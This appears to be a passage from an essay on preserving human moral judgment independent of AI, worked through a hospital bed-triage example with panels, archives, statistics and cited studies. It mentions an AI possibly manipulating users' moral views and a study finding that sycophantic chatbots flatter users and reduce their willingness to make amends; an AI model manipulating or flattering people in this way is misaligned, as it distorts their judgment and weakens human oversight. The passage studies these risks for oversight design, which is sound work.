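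People also differ in how likely they are to start using AI, which slows the decline but makes the remaining group less typical. Suppose half of the panel's members start at a rate of 35% a year and the other half at 5%. The first year's average is still 20%, but after five years 44% of members have yet to start, compared with 33% if everyone had the same 20% rate. Nearly nine in ten of them are from the reluctant half. If reluctant members also tend to distrust machines, the panel will object to more and more of the AI's rankings even if no member changes their mind. The hospital should therefore record members' attitudes to technology when they join and adjust for them later.

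Children's moral judgment is harder to keep independent of AI. Adults who avoid chatbots today formed most of their moral views before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and adults who stop using them may gradually return to those views. A child who grows up among AI users has no earlier views to return to. Even if the child never uses a chatbot, their parents may have asked one how to settle a quarrel between siblings, and their teacher may have used one to plan a lesson on fairness.

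A panel could admit only people who were already adults in November 2022, but by the end of 2034 it would have no members under 30 and could not show how young people would judge without AI. Communities that avoid AI on principle could supply younger members, but their judgments would also reflect whatever else their communities teach. Raising children away from AI to keep a comparison group would be wrong, since they cannot agree to it and might miss out on a great deal.

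Children have always taken moral views from the people and media around them, so AI influence on their upbringing is not necessarily harmful. But a few companies' models may now influence most families at once. This matters for oversight because, if those models share a moral mistake, a generation that grew up with it may not recognize it.

### When a recorded judgment goes out of date

An institution can avoid the shortage of unexposed people by recording many judgments now. How long the records stay useful depends partly on how stable moral judgments are without any AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared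 twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them.

The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight counts, and less consistent when the advantages were more evenly divided.

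These figures understate how often two answers from the same person will differ. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, two of their answers differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. So about a third of the time, a member's sealed verdict on a hard case could contradict the one they would have given a few days later. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and a doctor reviewing a real patient's file might be more consistent.

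The instability seemed to come partly from noise and partly from people changing their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact about the patients. Some people came to rely more on the fact they cared about most. Others kept roughly the same weights but still gave inconsistent answers, and a third group changed their weights considerably. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the models agreed, though the trend was weak.

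Even a clear shift in weights can have more than one cause. Someone who considers fewer facts by the fifth session may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired of the questions. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show which cause is at work, and that studies also need to collect people's reasons.

Timing can separate noise from change to some extent. Noise makes people contradict themselves about as often after a week as after a year, while real changes of view add up. Let d₀ be the share of cases on which members contradict themselves within a week, and d₁ the share after a year. If noise affects both answers equally, the share of views that have really changed is

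x = (d₁ − d₀) / (1 − 2d₀).

If members contradict themselves on 15% of cases within a week and 25% after a year, then x, the share of cases on which their view has really reversed, is 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. This is larger than the ten-point difference because members whose view has reversed sometimes give their old answer by accident, which hides the change.

Noise should also push verdicts in both directions. If a member's new verdicts all favour younger patients, and the member can explain why and gives the same answers a week later, they have probably changed their mind. The hospital can then check whether the unexposed panel changed in the same way over the same year. If only the AI users did, AI is a likely cause.

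A securely stored archive cannot be contaminated later, whatever happens to the people who wrote it or their culture, so it is the only one of these sources that could still show what people thought before AI was everywhere. But it covers only the questions people asked at the time. For example, if a new treatment lets some patients recover at home, verdicts from 2026 won't settle whether those patients should give up their hospital beds.

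Written reasons help because a principle can apply to a case its author never saw, but two people may apply the same principle in different ways. If the hospital asks an AI to work out what the board of 2026 would have said, the answer is the AI's judgment and no longer an independent moral signal.

Old judgments can also be wrong. In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would receive dialysis, considering factors such as income and occupation. AI had no influence on its decisions, but few hospitals would want to follow them today. When current judgments differ from archived ones, the cause may be moral progress, AI influence or both.

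The hospital should therefore add new cases to its archive every year and have people judge some old cases again alongside them, to measure how far views have moved since the first entries. The new entries will cover current questions, but the people judging them will have had more exposure to AI, so the hospital should record each person's AI use with their verdict.

### How the four proposals compare

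Nobody has measured most of the speeds in this table in a working institution, so they are estimates from the evidence and examples above.

| Proposal | What ends its independence | How fast | Whether it can be renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed panel | Members start using AI or pick up its views from other people | Half the members in about three years if 20% start each year; the speed of indirect exposure is unknown | Yes, while unexposed people remain; former users are a partial substitute after months without AI |
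| Precommitted judgments | Members' earlier AI use shapes new entries; old entries stay independent but go out of date | New entries can lose independence within weeks of regular use; old ones become less relevant as views and questions change | New entries are only as independent as their authors; nobody can recreate old ones |
| Advisers from different developers | Members are exposed from the start; the protection that remains ends if the models come to share the same errors | Possibly at the next model update | Yes, if the hospital can find models that make different errors |
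| Adversarial review | Reviewers defer to the AI, use it to write objections or start objecting by rote | Probably within months for reviewers who use AI daily | Yes, by replacing reviewers, ideally with unexposed people |

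## What to do when independent judges and the AI disagree

If a hospital has some people judge cases independently of the AI, they will eventually disagree with it. For example, a panel, or one member in a sealed verdict, might give a bed to one patient when the AI ranked another first. The disagreement alone doesn't show which judgment is wrong.

The answer depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong in general. The judges in the running example object to 70% of wrong verdicts and 20% of right ones, so an objection multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by 3.5. If e is the AI's error rate, the chance that the AI is wrong when a judge objects is

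0.7e / (0.7e + 0.2(1 − e)).

| AI's error rate | Wrong rankings objected to, per 1,000 | Right rankings objected to, per 1,000 | Chance the AI is wrong, given an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 198 | 3% |
| 5% | 35 | 190 | 16% |
| 20% | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| 40% | 280 | 120 | 70% |

If the hospital automatically follows every objection, its accuracy improves only when the AI's error rate is above 2/9, or about 22%. If the AI is wrong 40% of the time, this policy raises accuracy from 60% to 76%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the policy lowers accuracy from 95% to 79.5%, because the hospital throws out more than five right rankings for every wrong one it corrects.

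Agreement among several objectors helps if they tend to err on different cases. When two judges with unrelated errors both object, the break-even error rate falls to about 7.5%, and with three, to 2.3%. Even a panel of hundreds would not bring it to zero, because its members share blind spots.

### When a closer look is worth its price

An objection that is probably mistaken can still deserve a second look. In the breast screening trial described earlier, most of the women whom senior readers called back because of an AI's warnings had no cancer, and nobody would call their appointments a scandal. A check is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its own cost plus the cost of false alarms:

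e × d × H > c + (1 − e) × f × A.

Here d is the share of wrong verdicts that the judges object to (0.7), f is the share of right verdicts they object to (0.2), H is the harm prevented by correcting a wrong verdict, c is the cost of checking one case, and A is the cost of a false alarm.

If a judge's objection automatically overrides the AI, the harm from a false alarm (A) is about the same as the harm a correction prevents (H). The check would then be worthwhile only if the AI's error rate were above 22%, even if judging took no time. If an objection only starts a review, A is a few hours of staff time. Suppose a judge spends 15 minutes on each case, a review takes six hours, and the AI is wrong 5% of the time. The check is then worthwhile if correcting a wrong ranking is worth more than about 40 hours of work. At an error rate of 1%, the figure is about 205 hours. Correcting a ranking that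 could kill someone is worth far more than that, but correcting one that decides who gets a room with a window is not.

This calculation assumes that reviewers can tell valid objections from mistaken ones. At a 5% error rate, reviewers who upheld more than about 18% of the mistaken objections would create more errors than they corrected, even if they upheld every valid one. If the hospital reviews past cases, the patient has already received the bed or gone without, so H covers only later patients who would suffer from the same mistake.

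The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows e for moral verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' ethics and found that 52 scored the models against a reference answer, such as a crowd's vote or an expert's opinion. Reasonable people disagree about many of these questions, so a mismatch with the reference may not be an error. Only ten of the evaluations tested whether a verdict was at least reasonable.

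Checking is more useful when the hospital doesn't know the AI's error rate, e. Suppose it thinks e is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. The judges would object to 22.5% of the better system's rankings and 40% of the worse one's, so checking a hundred cases would usually be enough to tell which system the hospital has. To interpret the results, the hospital needs at least a fair idea of how often its judges object to correct rankings and to incorrect ones.

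### Whether the AI is the better judge

If the AI reasons about ethics better than the panel does, it probably makes few errors on these questions, and the panel should not overrule it. When people compare moral advice from models and humans without knowing which is which, they often prefer the models' advice.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed US adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by GPT-4 and one by a university undergraduate. According to The Psychologist, people tended to rate GPT-4's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this result to GPT-4's style.

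Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a tougher competitor, the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to Landes and colleagues, people rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct. Some of the columns may have been in the model's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided that problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of the columnist's writing to imitate, which weakens the objection about style. Raters found the two sources about equally useful. Those who had to choose picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. A small group of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics picked it 55.5% of the time, too close to 50% to show a preference.

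Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested what models notice in a dilemma. They had models list what a good analysis should consider, and compared the lists with ones that philosophers had written. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a related comparison, philosophers missed more than twice as many of the models' points as models missed of theirs. Much of the difference was general guidance, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On consequences and harms, each side raised about 900 points that the other missed. Four much smaller models covered 81% to 86% of the philosophers' points, so a high score may not take much skill. Zhu and Lazar say that their method can't fully test whether a model reaches a reasonable recommendation.

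Models may be particularly good at finding a way out of a dilemma. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), compromises written by people won only 29% of head-to-head comparisons with compromises written by three models. If a hospital's AI suggests that one patient could safely move to another ward, the hospital should welcome the suggestion, whatever the panel thinks of the original ranking.

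*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that six models did as well as laypeople or better on standard dilemmas, which already single out the relevant facts. When the researchers buried those facts among irrelevant details, three of the six did worse than laypeople at finding them. Patients' files look more like the second test. The models are old, though, and newer ones may well have closed the gap.

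Most of these results depend on how people rate answers, and people are not very reliable judges of moral advice. Kilov and colleagues' lay raters saw no difference in quality between professional philosophers' answers and ordinary people's. Either training in ethics doesn't help or the raters couldn't see that it did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated a chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality when it flattered them, even though the flattery made them less willing to make amends after a conflict. If the hospital cited high ratings as proof that its AI should overrule the panel, it would still be relying on human moral judgment, in a form that flattery can distort.

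### What is wrong with the panel

The AI may be better than these panel members even if it is no better than people in general. Members who avoid AI may not know that a new drug has changed a patient's prospects. In the trial described earlier, analysts who worked without AI made serious errors more often than those who used it. Thorough briefings reduce this problem, and the hospital should check whether a disagreement is about facts before treating it as a moral one.

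The panel needs views that the AI under review did not cause. Nobody's views are free of all influence, and a critic could fairly ask why the influence of parents, schools, churches and television is acceptable when a chatbot's is not. Those sources can be wrong, but a view learned from a sermon in 1995 is still independent of the AI. These influences also vary more from one member to the next than a single chatbot's advice does, although people from one town can share many prejudices.

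A harder objection is that keeping people away from AI also keeps them away from its good arguments. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) discusses both when moral advice from a machine can improve people and the risk that it erodes their skills. If the AI has found a sound argument against the panel's verdict that the panel has never heard, keeping that verdict preserves a mistake. The hospital can show members the argument after they have recorded their verdict. This exposes them to the AI's reasoning on that subject, so new members have to replace them for similar cases.

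People also mark down moral advice because an AI wrote it. When Meincke and colleagues hid the source of each piece of advice, 54% of choices favoured GPT-4's, compared with 47% when they named it. Before seeing any advice, people wanted to hear from an AI in only 27% of cases, though part of that difference may come from a change in the question. In the experiment on old GPT-3.5 models described earlier, from *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants agreed with the models' answers more than with people's on dilemmas such as pushing the stranger off the bridge. Across the whole experiment, though, they agreed less with answers they thought came from a machine. They were guessing at the source, so some may have disliked an answer first and then attributed it to a machine.

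Bias against AI authorship can't affect a panel that judges before it sees the AI's verdict, but it can affect reviewers who compare the two sides. Someone should rewrite both sides in the same format to hide who wrote them, because Garcia and colleagues' participants used length, typos and the word "I" to guess. The reviewers can learn the sources once they have voted, so that nobody is deceived for long. Hiding the sources also protects against the opposite error, *automation bias*, which means placing too much confidence in a machine's recommendation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that this error is common too.

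### Authority and detection

Most of these objections count against letting the panel decide cases, but they are much weaker against using it to detect change. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy will still show that someone has gained weight. Similarly, a panel with outdated facts and local prejudices can still show that AI users' verdicts have shifted while its own have not, as long as its faults stay roughly constant. The hospital can then investigate why the verdicts diverged, even if it doesn't believe the panel is right.

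A panel with no power is easy to ignore. A reasonable middle course is to let it require that a question be discussed, but not decide the answer.

Who should settle a disagreement between human judges and an AI is partly a political question. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats moral disagreement as a challenge to both the justification and the legitimacy of an AI's verdicts. It describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's verdicts and could not learn from two who disagreed. Whoever chose the ethicist in effect chose whose ethics the program would follow. A modern model learns from far more people, but somebody still decides how it handles their disagreements. This matters in triage because, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models' choices between kidney patients differ systematically from people's when ethical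 considerations compete.

Some philosophers would want people to decide even if the AI were better at it. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. Most of us readily follow a map app but would feel uneasy about someone who ran their life by the moral one. Landes and colleagues count Howell among the philosophers who think such deference limits moral growth. The public seems to share some of this unease. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found, in an experiment with 302 people, more support for an AI that checks whether others follow moral rules than for one that makes the moral decisions.

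The panel is still not the right body to decide, because nobody elected its members and they qualified by not using chatbots. If legitimacy requires that humans decide, the decision should go to people who answer to the public, such as the hospital's trustees, or to a group large and varied enough to represent the public.

### Four ways to respond

| Rule | What happens to the AI's verdict | Where it works best | Main danger |
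|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The panel's verdict replaces it | The AI is often wrong, or following the panel does little harm if the panel is mistaken | It discards more right verdicts than wrong ones if the AI is good |
| Delay | It waits for a fixed period | The decision can wait and more facts are on the way | People suffer while they wait, and repeated delays amount to a veto |
| Referral | A larger group of people decides | The same question of values keeps coming up | It is slow and expensive, and most of the group will be AI users |
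| Publication | It stands, and anyone can read the objections | Disagreements are frequent and each one matters little | Nobody acts on them, and the publicity exposes future panel members to the AI's arguments |

Overriding the AI is easiest to defend when the panel's option can be reversed and the AI's cannot. If the AI recommends stopping a treatment and the panel objects, continuing for another day usually leaves both options open. When two patients need one bed, neither choice is safer in this way, and a delay may harm both. The hospital should therefore decide current cases under its existing rules and take up disagreements when it reviews the policies behind them.

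Delaying the decision and referring it to a larger group work well together, because the hospital needs an interim rule while the group meets. The group's size does more to make the decision legitimate than to make it accurate. Each member should seal a verdict before hearing either side, because otherwise the AI's influence may spread to more people.

Publishing a disagreement takes little effort and lets the hospital hear from people it would not have thought to ask, including patients' groups and other hospitals that use the same system. Readers may be able to identify a patient when the illness is rare or there are few similar cases, so the hospital should publish the type of case and the vote but leave out the patient's file.

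### A case worked through to a decision

In this invented case, two patients have the same chance of surviving if they get the last bed. One has liver failure after years of heavy drinking and the other has pneumonia. The AI puts the patient with pneumonia first because it treats the drinker's illness as avoidable, and it has used this tie-breaker all year.

The hospital asks an unexposed panel and a matched group of AI users, 385 people in each, whether drinking should count in such a tie. It asked the same question before it installed the system.

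| Share who say drinking should not count | Before the system | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Unexposed panel | 64% | 62% |
| AI users | 60% | 45% |

The users have moved 15 points towards the AI's view, and the panel has moved two. The gap is 13 points, with a margin of error of about ten. AI is a likely cause of the gap, though chance or other differences between the groups could also explain it.

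The hospital then has to find out what the groups disagree about. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares the judgments of people and models at successive stages of a healthcare decision, from whether a patient behaved responsibly, through what caused the disease, to who should get treatment. Asking about each stage separately shows that both groups attribute the illness to drinking and hold the patient about equally responsible. They disagree only on whether responsibility should affect who gets the bed, so giving the panel more medical facts would probably not resolve the disagreement.

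The users may have learned something from the AI, or it may have manipulated them. Manipulation in this sense doesn't require the AI to intend anything. It means that people would have moved whether or not the argument was any good. Asking them won't settle the matter, because Venerina and colleagues suggest that people work an AI's arguments into their own reasoning, and an argument that someone has absorbed feels like their own whether it is good or bad. Four tests give better evidence:

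- A random half of the panel reads the AI's argument next to the strongest reply that the hospital's adversarial reviewers can write. A good argument should move some of them.
- A random group of users, who have agreed to take part, hears the AI argue the opposite side. If they swing back just as readily, the merits of the argument probably had little to do with the original change.
- Users judge cases that the AI has not discussed with them, such as a climber hurt in a fall and a lifelong smoker. People who have learned a principle should apply it to them or be able to explain the difference.
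- Users see their own verdicts from before the system arrived, spend some weeks without AI, and judge again. A view they have thought through should survive better than one they merely picked up.

Suppose the panel members who read both arguments barely change their views, while the users shift back 12 points when the AI argues the other side. Suppose also that three-quarters of the users who would count drinking would not count climbing, that few can explain the difference, and that several of them return to their old view after a month. Together, these results look much more like persuasion than learning, although each has an innocent explanation. For example, the panel may be stubborn, and people are often inconsistent about views they formed without AI.

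If a third of the panel had switched to the AI's view after reading both sides, and the opposite argument had not swayed the users, the AI would probably have shown people something they had missed. The panel's original verdict would then be a poor reason to resist the change. The tests can still give the wrong result, because a misleading argument may persuade a panel if the reply to it is weak.

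The hospital still doesn't know whether drinking should count, but it has learned that its users' agreement with the AI is poor evidence for counting it. It suspends the tie-breaker for 60 days and draws lots instead, since this does little harm when both patients in a tie have the same chance of survival. Even if the AI was right, no additional patients are expected to die during the suspension.

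The question of whether to count patients' drinking goes to 60 local residents. They seal their first verdicts, read both arguments without labels, question two doctors and a former patient, and vote 41 to 19 against counting it. The trustees adopt the result and have the tie-breaker removed. They publish the votes, the test results and the minority's reasons, and agree to reopen the question if new evidence shows that heavy drinkers are less likely to survive than their scores suggest. Such evidence would be a medical reason to rank them lower that doesn't depend on blame.

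If the residents had voted the other way, the trustees would have restored the tie-breaker. The hospital would then have paid for the tests and meetings, and drawn lots for 60 days, because of the panel's objection.
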